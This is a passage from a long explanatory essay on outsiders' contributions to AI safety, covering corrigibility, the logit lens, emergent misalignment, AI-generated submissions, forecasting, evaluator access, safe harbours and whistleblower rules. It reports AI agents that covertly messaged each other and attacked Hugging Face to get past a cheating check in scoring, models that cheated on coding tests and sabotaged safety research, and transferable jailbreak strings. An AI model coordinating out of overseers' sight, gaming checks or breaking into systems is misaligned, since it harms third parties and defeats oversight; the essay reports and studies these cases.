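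Deaths are also an imprecise measure of tired doctors' mistakes, because nurses, pharmacists and senior doctors catch many of the mistakes in time. In 2004 Christopher Landrigan and colleagues had observers follow first-year trainees in intensive care, and found that the trainees made 36 per cent more serious errors on the traditional schedule of long shifts than on a schedule with shorter ones. But when his team tested shorter shifts in six children's intensive care units, they reported in 2020 that trainees made more errors on the shorter shifts. This was probably because some hospitals had not hired enough people to fill the gaps, so each trainee had more patients.

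Another drawback of shorter shifts is that patients pass more often from a tired doctor who knows the case to a fresh one who does not. In FIRST, 13 per cent of trainees under the standard rules said they had had to leave during an operation, compared with 7 per cent under the flexible rules. But a count of patient deaths leaves out the risk to trainees of driving after long shifts. Laura Barger and colleagues surveyed 2,737 first-year trainees and found in 2005 that they were more than twice as likely to crash their cars after a shift of 24 hours or more as after a shorter one.

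In 2017 the accrediting body dropped the 16-hour limit, partly because of FIRST, and kept the 80-hour weekly limit, which was a reasonable reading of the evidence. It is still uncertain whether the 80-hour limit saves lives. Kevin Volpp and colleagues compared deaths before and after 2003 in hospitals with many trainees and hospitals with few. They found no clear change among Medicare patients but some improvement in veterans' hospitals. Zion's campaign, like the one against the Corvair, changed an industry's rules based on a case that may not have supported his conclusion.

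### Safety claims that no trial can settle

The insulin trial worked because the outcome was frequent, quick and easy to measure, and the people at risk could agree to take part. Many of the warnings in the case histories lack at least one of these features. It would be unethical to give lead-contaminated water to half of a city's children, so Mona Hanna-Attisha had to rely on a before-and-after comparison. Most trials end too soon to detect a harm that takes 30 years to appear. Security defences are hard to test because attackers can read about a new one and change tactics.

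Measures to prevent rare disasters are the hardest to test in trials. Suppose a new safety system would halve the yearly chance of a core melting in a nuclear reactor, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. A trial would need about 470,000 years of reactor operation in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that improvement. The world's roughly 440 operating reactors would take more than 2,000 years to provide that much data. Daniel Ford and Henry Kendall could not have proved their case against emergency cooling by counting accidents, so they had to argue that the government should check its calculations against experiments.

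## What outsiders have contributed to AI safety, and the noise

The disaster that AI safety researchers most want to prevent has never happened, so they have no accidents to count. The field began with arguments about machines that nobody had built, and many of the people willing to spend their careers on those arguments came from outside computer science departments and AI companies.

### A field founded by outsiders

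The first warnings came from established people. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, and that people would need it to stay docile. Vernor Vinge, a computer science professor and science fiction writer, made a similar argument in 1993. Neither man built a research programme on how to control such machines.

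Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Clarke and Eddy considered as a possible Cassandra, began as an amateur and never attended high school. As a teenager he read Vinge and wanted superintelligent machines as soon as possible, and in 2000 he co-founded an institute to build one. He soon came to see such a machine as a danger, and the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned to the problem of controlling it. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a discussion site where much of the field's early work appeared. Nick Bostrom, also an outsider but an academic philosopher at Oxford, brought the argument about this danger to a wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014).

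Established researchers can also start fields, as John von Neumann did when he helped found game theory and Claude Shannon did when he helped found the mathematical study of secret codes. But around 2000, when AI programs could hardly tell a cat from a dog, AI researchers had reputations to lose by talking about superintelligence, while a self-taught 20-year-old had none to lose.

### What the field kept and what it dropped

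The founders' most lasting contribution was a set of concepts. One is corrigibility, which Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues defined in a 2015 paper as a machine's willingness to let its makers correct it or switch it off. They showed why this is hard to design. Suppose a machine expects 100 units of whatever it values if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off. It gains by disabling the switch. If its designers add a reward of 120 for being switched off, it gains by pressing the switch itself. A reward of exactly 100 makes it indifferent, but then it has no reason to keep the switch working.

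Professionals took up some of these worries and made them testable. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities, described several as experiments on ordinary machine-learning systems, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it was never told to avoid doing so. AI companies now test whether their models cheat or resist being switched off, and Anthropic discusses corrigibility by name in the principles it publishes for its Claude models.

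The founders' technical programme fared much worse. MIRI had hoped to work out a mathematical theory of ideal reasoning and then build a safe machine on it. Engineers instead built powerful AI by training huge networks on text, and nobody fully understands how these networks work. MIRI said in 2020 that its main line of research since 2017 had largely failed, and in 2024 it shifted its effort to public communication and policy. Nobody has built the machine Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, which would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster.

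Critics also point to Yudkowsky's predictions. In a 2022 essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel wrote that Yudkowsky expected in 1999 that dangerous nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and thought in 2001 that his own small team would probably create a superhuman AI around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel was arguing that people deferred to Yudkowsky too much, so he had reason to choose bad examples, and Yudkowsky was barely an adult when he made these forecasts. But people far from a field tend to make this kind of error.

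Two later disputes are harder to settle. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one small team might suddenly pull far ahead of the world by finding a few key insights. Progress since then has taken enormous amounts of data and money, much as Hanson expected, though Yudkowsky replied that a program that mastered Go from scratch within days supported his side. It is still unclear whether AI that does its own research will produce a sudden jump. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that MIRI had expected that getting a machine to understand human values would be hard, and that GPT-4 understood them fairly well. Yudkowsky and his colleagues answered that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values but doubted that it would act on them.

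The founders' central claim, that a superintelligent machine would probably destroy humanity, therefore remains untested, although experiments have confirmed milder versions of some of the behaviour they described. The founders clearly changed practice, but not only in the direction they wanted. DeepMind's founders met an early investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building general AI and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. If Altman is right, the founders' warning helped create companies of the kind they were warning about. Nobody can yet say whether the founders made the world safer on balance.

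### Reading a model's unfinished guesses

Narrower technical results are easier to judge. In August 2020 a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist posted a method called the logit lens on LessWrong. It shows how a language model's prediction of the next word develops inside the model.

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to those numbers. The largest version of GPT-2, one of the models nostalgebraist examined, has 48 layers and uses lists of 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the model rescales the list and multiplies it by a fixed table of numbers, W, to get a score, or logit, for each of about 50,000 possible tokens. It then converts the scores into probabilities.

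Everyone knew how to do this after the last layer. Nostalgebraist did it after every layer. If h is the list of numbers after some layer, then:

guess after that layer = softmax(W × norm(h))

Here "norm" is the rescaling, and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. The middle layers often already gave plausible next words, and later layers refined them. Anyone with a copy of GPT-2 could check this in an afternoon.

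The method worked poorly on some other models, whose early layers seem to store information in a different form. Nora Belrose and colleagues fixed much of this in 2023 with the tuned lens, which first translates each layer's numbers into the form the last layer uses. For each layer, they trained a table A and a list b to bring the new guess, softmax(W × norm(A × h + b)), as close as possible to the model's final answer. Belrose worked at EleutherAI, a research group that began as volunteers in an online chat room.

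Academics and companies have used these lenses to learn things that a model's output does not show. In 2024 Chris Wendler and colleagues at a Swiss university gave Llama 2 a French word to translate into Chinese, and found that the middle layers often favoured the English word. In 2025 Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The logit lens helped them recover the word from inside the model. It might one day help researchers detect when a model is hiding something more important.

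The logit lens passes the first test and, for research practice, the second. There is no good evidence that it passes the third, since nobody has shown that it prevented a harmful act by a model in public use. It shows only what can be decoded with the model's final table, so it would miss a worrying thought stored in another form. It is still a good example of an outsider's contribution. GPT-2 was free to download, the post included code, and nostalgebraist was clearly able to do the field's work, whatever their credentials.

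### A narrow lesson that spread

The next discovery came from outsiders who were professionals. Truthful AI is a small non-profit in Berkeley led by Owain Evans, a former Oxford researcher. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Evans and six others from several institutions published *Emergent Misalignment*. They had come across the effect the paper describes while studying whether models can describe habits picked up in training.

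They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics or people. The team then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of eight questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

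Two comparison models behaved normally. The team trained one on secure code and the other on the same flawed code, but with the user saying it was for a class on computer security. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect. The model that misbehaved seems to have learned something like "I am the kind of assistant that harms people without telling them", and applied it everywhere.

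Other teams soon confirmed this. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, in models as small as half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). OpenAI's researchers reproduced it and found a pattern of internal activity, which they called a "toxic persona", that largely controlled it. They also found that training on a few hundred good examples could restore normal behaviour. Nature published a version of the original paper in January 2026.

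Anthropic then put the finding into practice. In November 2025 it reported that a model which learned to cheat on programming tests also behaved worse in other ways, and in one experiment tried to sabotage safety research about 12 per cent of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that exercise cut the other bad behaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model went on cheating. This remedy follows the same logic as Betley's classroom comparison. Anthropic said it had begun using the remedy to train its Claude models.

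This is the clearest case in AI safety of an outside finding with a traceable effect on practice. The claim was true, at least one large company changed its training, and experiments showed less of the bad behaviour. Nobody knows whether fewer people were harmed, because the same model trained without the remedy can't be observed. Access also mattered. Betley's team could work on GPT-4o because OpenAI sold a service for training it further, but only OpenAI could look inside the model.

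### Who deserves the credit

*Emergent Misalignment* had university researchers, a government scientist and a podcast host among its authors, which shows how hard it is to divide credit between universities and the movement that grew around the founders. Much of that movement overlaps with effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have funded a large part of AI safety research. In 2020 some effective altruists argued online about whether universities or the movement had done more.

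One side argued that universities employ far more researchers on relevant subjects, such as making AI systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, than the movement does. Even if 80 per cent of the value of their work is lost because they have other aims, the total is large. The other side replied that the loss is much greater than 80 per cent, because the central problems need people who are trying to solve them. One researcher put the movement's share of the useful work at about 70 per cent. Another participant was unsure whether working on a topic without caring about catastrophic risk loses 10 per cent of the value or 98 per cent.

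The share of useful safety work that academics do depends on how much less their work is worth than a dedicated safety researcher's, which is uncertain. Suppose there are 1,000 relevant academics and 100 dedicated safety researchers (both figures are invented). If each academic's work is worth 10 per cent less, academics do 90 per cent of the useful work. If it is worth 80 per cent less, they do two thirds, and if it is worth 98 per cent less, they do one sixth.

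Tracing the history of one method is more useful than estimating what share of the work outsiders did. Sparse autoencoders break a network's internal activity into pieces that people can often name, such as references to a particular city. The neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed the underlying idea in 1996 to explain how the brain processes images. In 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, several of them independent researchers, and a team at Anthropic separately applied it to language models. Without the neuroscientists, the method might not have existed, but they were not working on AI safety and would not have applied it there.

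The movement's success has also given it some of the weaknesses of insiders. Some members complained that newcomers had to accept Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments to be taken seriously, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Others replied that leading researchers already disagreed with much of the two men's writing. Both can be true, since people may reject a founder's conclusions and still work on the problems he chose.

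### Breakthroughs by chatbot

In mid-2025, the LessWrong moderator Raemon wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts claiming they had discovered an "emergent, recursive process" while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table then showed an average of about eight a day, up from less than one. Moderators had about 30 new users to process each morning, and Raemon thought they probably rejected more than three quarters of them for submitting AI-written junk.

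The chatbots were probably part of the cause. One user spent 20 minutes asking several of them where to publish such material, and every one suggested LessWrong. The site may therefore receive an unusually large share of these posts, so its numbers are a poor basis for estimating how many people have had the experience.

The guide *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (eggsyntax, 2025) lists typical signs of a false breakthrough: a chatbot has confirmed it during a long conversation, the person has published nothing in the subject, and words such as "recursive", "quantum" and "coherence" keep appearing. It recommends showing the idea to a different model with no memory of the conversation, without saying whose idea it is, because models tend to praise their users' work. The next steps are to write down a prediction that could fail, test it, and then send experts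 a short, plain summary for feedback. One commenter objected that a lot of real science has no hypothesis or experiment, and that knowing what others have already done matters more. The guide also warns that a chatbot's involvement doesn't show that an idea is wrong, and this warning has become more important as models have improved.

Eight months after the first complaint, Raemon reported fewer posts about awakened machines and more describing months of experiments on the inner workings of models. The senders often said they were not experts but had made an honest effort to check their results. These posts sounded plausible at a glance, and the moderators disagreed about whether a couple of them were legitimate. Curl's reports became easier to check as AI tools improved, but there is no equivalent of a working demonstration for a claim that an experiment reveals something important about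 how a model thinks.

LessWrong responded by screening the writing. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time writers from using any AI-written text but let established users use AI as an assistant if they checked and revised the results. In 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* announced that AI-written text must go in labelled blocks and that software would reject posts that scored too high on an AI detector, whether they came from new or established users. Authors may still use AI for research, code and light editing. The moderators' main reason was that readers take a post as testimony about what its author believes, and an author who did not write a sentence may be unable to defend it.

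Nanda objected that, as he read the rule, he would have to label several of his widely read posts as AI content, because he dictates drafts and has a model tidy them up. The moderators replied that his posts scored zero on the detector and were fine. Another user complained that the rule would group good alignment research that someone had spent weeks guiding an AI through with the junk. A third defended the rule by calling writing a "proof-of-work", meaning that the effort it took used to show that someone had thought about the subject.

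As the third user noted, AI has removed most of the work of writing a long technical post. That work once took days, which discouraged people with little to say. A rule about prose is a reasonable stopgap for a handful of moderators, but it will also turn away some people with sound ideas, and nobody has measured how many.

### Limits at arXiv

The same problem has reached arXiv, the website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers. These figures measure the workload, but we can infer little from them about the share of junk, since many of the extra papers may be good.

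arXiv has tightened its rules four times in a year:

- In October 2025 its computer science section stopped considering review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review, as *Attention Authors* (2025) announced. The site was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, according to 404 Media.
- Since 21 January 2026 a first-time author has needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field, and a university email address is no longer enough. Jones (2026) quotes the chair of arXiv's editorial council, Ralph Wijers, who said the rule was mostly meant to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending rubbish.
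- Authors who leave clear signs of unchecked AI output in a paper now risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). The signs include references to papers that don't exist. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* gives another example, a note from the chatbot telling the author to fill in the real numbers.
- Since 1 October 2026 nobody may submit more than two papers a month or have more than three under consideration, and rejected papers count towards the monthly total. Avasthi (2026) objects that the number of volunteer moderators now decides how much science people can publish. She also notes that submissions to the site's AI section grew more than sixfold in two years.

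The suspension rule seems the fairest, because it penalises a fault that anyone can verify and careful authors can avoid. The monthly limit will rarely affect an amateur with one idea. But the endorsement rule does burden outsiders, because a newcomer with a sound result has to find an established author willing to vouch for it. That is easy for a graduate student and difficult for someone who knows nobody in the field. The rule on position papers also matters to AI safety, where people have often introduced a new problem by arguing for it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did roughly that on arXiv.

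SocArXiv, a similar service for the social sciences, went further and turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026).

### Scoring the forecasts

Unlike most of this material, forecasts leave a record that researchers can score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The participants included 89 superforecasters, who were generalists with excellent results in earlier contests, and 80 specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI specialist gave 3 per cent.

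Nobody can score those answers yet, but the tournament also asked about the near future, and in 2025 the institute checked the questions whose answers were known. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate. On AI, both expected much slower progress than occurred, and the generalist superforecasters did worse than the specialists. For four questions about AI test results, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what actually happened, and the specialists 24.6 per cent.

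One of the four questions was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so that July. The superforecasters had put the chance at 2.3 per cent and the specialists at 8.6 per cent. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 per cent, in a public disagreement with a fellow alignment researcher who said 8 per cent. All of them thought it unlikely, but Yudkowsky, the self-taught outsider, was the least wrong. One question is much too little evidence to outweigh his failed predictions about 2010.

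Benjamin Todd (October 2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of more recent forecasts and found a similar order. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had passed that by July. Todd himself predicted that the best models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94 per cent by September.

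So a good general record did not make up for unfamiliarity with the subject. Company leaders had seen models that nobody else had, and this seems to have helped their accuracy more than their interest in selling AI hurt it. But these scores measure accuracy about how fast AI would improve. They can't show who is right about its dangers, and company leaders have a stronger motive to be wrong about danger than about speed. The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risk.

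Experts' and superforecasters' longer-range forecasts have moved closer together. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens within the century. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

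Outsiders have also made some good forecasts. In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had not yet joined OpenAI, posted a year-by-year story called *What 2026 Looks Like* on LessWrong. In it he predicted that chatbots would become popular and that the US would restrict chip sales to China. People remember the story because so much of it came true, but nobody has scored all the similar stories posted at the time.

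### Claims without an agreed check

Nobody can yet calculate a valid-report rate for AI safety like the ones for curl or Facebook. LessWrong could publish the share of submissions it rejects, but a rejection often means only that the text looked AI-written or did not fit the site's discussions. That share would not measure how many submissions are correct, because the site rejects true results written in chatbot prose and may accept mistaken essays written in good English.

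Some claims are easier to check than others. Emergent misalignment was a claim about existing models, and Betley's team released the training examples, so other laboratories could repeat the experiment within weeks. A claim that a training method makes models more honest is harder to check, because a model may behave well only in the situations that researchers thought to test. A claim that the method will still work on an AI much smarter than its testers can't be checked until such an AI exists, and by then a mistake might do great harm. Specialists disagree about many claims of this last kind, so a panel of them could not settle which reports were valid.

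Part of the rate could be measured. LessWrong could draw a random sample of rejected posts that describe experiments, remove the names, and pay researchers to repeat the work. The share that held up, say 2 of 100, would show roughly how much sound work the filter rejects. Raemon's moderators already struggle to get through each morning's queue, so someone else would need to run the study.

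## Access, legal protection and reporting channels in AI safety

An outsider who wants to test a claim about an AI model usually needs the cooperation of the company that built it. The company decides who may use the model and on what terms, and it can ignore the results. Whether the six conditions suggested by the Cumbrian case hold therefore depends heavily on what a handful of companies allow and on a few new laws that limit their discretion.

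### Three kinds of access

| Access | What an outsider can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | Run it, alter it and study its internal activity | How stronger, unreleased models behave |
| Public interface | Send requests and read the answers | Internal activity, filters and unannounced changes |
| Negotiated inside access | See internal data and question staff | Whatever the company withholds |

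Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give outsiders the most freedom, because no company can close a researcher's account mid-project. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gave this as one reason so much independent testing used Meta's Llama 2. But companies keep their strongest models on their own computers, and results from weaker models may not apply to the stronger ones.

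Anyone with an account can question a stronger model through its public interface, but sees only the answers. If a request fails, the researcher often can't tell whether the model refused it or a separate filter blocked it. The company may also replace the model without notice, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

The third kind of access has to be negotiated, and its extent varies widely. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. METR had access to the model for ten business days, along with Anthropic's own scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee (METR, 2026). Anthropic could edit the published summary, though METR approved the final text. In October Anthropic went much further and announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update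 on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can still make them redact sensitive findings.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. Each agent had to break into a piece of software using a specified flaw. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave each other messages, and hundreds went on to attack Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

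Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but only OpenAI had the transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI let in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they were shown. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing.

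At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out that this left gaps, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much larger set. To check that the new set was nearly complete, they drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the message board. Outsiders who rely on records chosen by a company need a check like this, because the company could leave out the worst ones, on purpose or by accident.

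METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, because they could already produce the answers and were trying to get past a check for cheating in the scoring program. OpenAI had not built that check. The Decoder had earlier reported, based on OpenAI's first account, that the agents were trying to steal the answers.

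These findings are less certain than they appear, because the transcripts were far too long for three people to read and the investigators had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of the same model. In its reading, Sol made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and it tended to accept the attackers' view of what they were doing. METR did not notice it lying but was not confident that it would have noticed.

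The agreement with OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions, none of which covered how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or how agents had later broken into OpenAI's own systems. METR could not query the model behind most of the attack either, because OpenAI had shut it down. METR could therefore explain what the agents had done, but could not estimate how likely a later model is to do the same.

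OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, though METR said the text noted every omission important to its conclusions. METR also admitted that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. Critics online blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted an investigator as independent as the National Transportation Safety Board, which does not need an airline's invitation to examine a crash. That independence seems right for the worst incidents. But METR only started pressing publicly for investigations of this kind on 28 July and had an agreement with OpenAI the next day, faster than any legislature could have acted.

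### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's other large review was about the speed of AI development. If AI does more and more of the work of building better AI, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone knows how to control them. From August to October 2026, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR* (2026).

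Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

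Outsiders can't check all the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

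Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason for them is plausible, since instructions for speeding up AI research would be valuable to its rivals and might make the problem worse. But a company that only wanted to protect its commercial secrets would give the same reason. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but wants Congress to demand the full version. A committee with subpoena power could check METR's reasoning without publishing it.

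The review was more useful for comparing Anthropic's public and private statements. According to Brinsa, the company told the public in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The private version of its report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, with a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

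METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. The timing suggests that METR's work may have had some influence, but Anthropic did not give it as the reason, and nobody yet knows whether the announcement improved safety.

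### Permission to test

Few outsiders will ever work inside Anthropic. The rest have to use the public interfaces, and the terms of service for most of these ban requests that a safety tester needs to make, such as asking for instructions for a weapon. A company can close the account of anyone who breaks the rules, and might sue.

Longpre and colleagues knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts. They name only one of these researchers, their co-author Reid Southen, an artist who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. Midjourney suspended him repeatedly without refunds, which cost him hundreds of dollars. The wider evidence that the rules deter research is thin. It comes from informal conversations among Longpre's group and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do this work anyway. The group acknowledges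 that this leaves out people who were put off altogether. A proper survey would have to find researchers who considered a test and dropped it.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, a commitment not to sue anyone who tests a model in good faith and follows published rules, such as reporting flaws promptly and usually keeping them confidential for up to 90 days. Several companies already had a safe harbour for security research, which covered problems like breaking into other people's accounts but didn't cover persuading a model to misbehave. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith, so researchers had little protection if the company disliked their results.

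The second promise is a technical safe harbour, which protects researchers' accounts. A university or non-profit could vouch for researchers in advance and take responsibility for their actions, or the company could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. The University of Michigan already does something similar for researchers who want Meta's social media data.

Criminals could pretend to be researchers. This isn't much of a problem for the legal promise, because a court can look afterwards at whether the person reported the flaw or exploited it. It is a bigger problem for accounts, because a company has to decide within minutes whether to cut off someone asking about nerve agents, before it can tell a researcher from a criminal. Vouching for researchers in advance handles this better than appeals do, but it favours people who already have a university's support, and an amateur like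 LeeAnne Walters would first need to find a sponsor.

Protecting researchers' accounts probably matters more than protecting researchers from legal action. American law had already become more tolerant of security research by 2022. In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress rejected a requested copyright exemption for testing AI models, after the Copyright Office advised that researchers' difficulties came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms.

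Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid outsiders to defeat their models' safeguards. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past a new set of filters, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying. Four got through all eight levels, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. In January 2026 HackerOne, a bug bounty company, published a standard safe harbour for AI research, under which organisations agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and waive conflicting terms of service. It protects only people who test the systems of organisations that have signed up.

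### Employees who speak up

AI safety meets two of the conditions unusually well. Most serious outsiders can speak the technical language of the companies' researchers, although this has become a weaker sign of competence now that chatbots can supply the vocabulary to people who don't understand it. Many also have friends or former colleagues among those researchers, but these allies are of limited use if they can't say what they know.

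In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. Those who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, refused to sign, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of what his family owned. After the report OpenAI dropped the threat and released former employees from the agreements. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause.

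The next month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, whereas many of the dangers that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after other routes had failed.

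California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. It protects employees who warn a manager, the state attorney general or federal authorities about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

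These provisions protect only employees whose job includes managing the risk of serious incidents. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. They would protect an AI company's equivalent of Roger Boisjoly for calling the attorney general, but not for calling a newspaper. Contractors and most engineers in other departments have to rely on older laws.

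In November 2025 the European Union's AI Office opened an encrypted channel through which people who work with AI developers can report breaches of the EU's AI Act anonymously and in any official EU language. EU rules against retaliation were due to extend to such reports in August 2026. Until then anonymity was the main protection, and it works badly when only a few people could have known about the breach.

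Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025. The bill would cover contractors and both current and former employees, and would stop companies from using contracts to remove its protection. A worker fired for making a report could win reinstatement and double back pay. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025, so protection in the United States still depended on which state a person worked in.

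### Why a model's flaw is harder to report than a bug

Companies have handled reports of software bugs for decades. In March 2025, Shayne Longpre and more than thirty co-authors, several of whom had worked on the safe harbour proposal, argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that AI needs its own reporting system. They recommended a standard form for reporting flaws, a programme at each company that accepts reports of any kind of flaw and protects the people who send them, and a shared centre that passes each report to every affected developer.

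Flaws in AI models are harder to report than ordinary software bugs because they are harder to reproduce. A bug usually appears every time someone repeats the right steps, but a model's output is partly random. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain question 1 per cent of the time. An engineer who tries the question 20 times has an 82 per cent chance (0.99^20) of seeing nothing wrong, and may dismiss the report as junk. The engineer would need about 300 tries to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the problem at least once. A useful report therefore has to include the model version, the exact wording of the question and the number of times the sender tried it.

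Models from different companies can also share flaws. In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of apparent gibberish that made open-weight models answer forbidden questions. The same strings often worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, even though the researchers had not used those models to find them. Reporting such a flaw to only one company leaves the others exposed, but publishing it lets attackers use it against all of them. CERT has long passed on reports of software flaws that affect several makers, and the proposed centre would do the same for AI.

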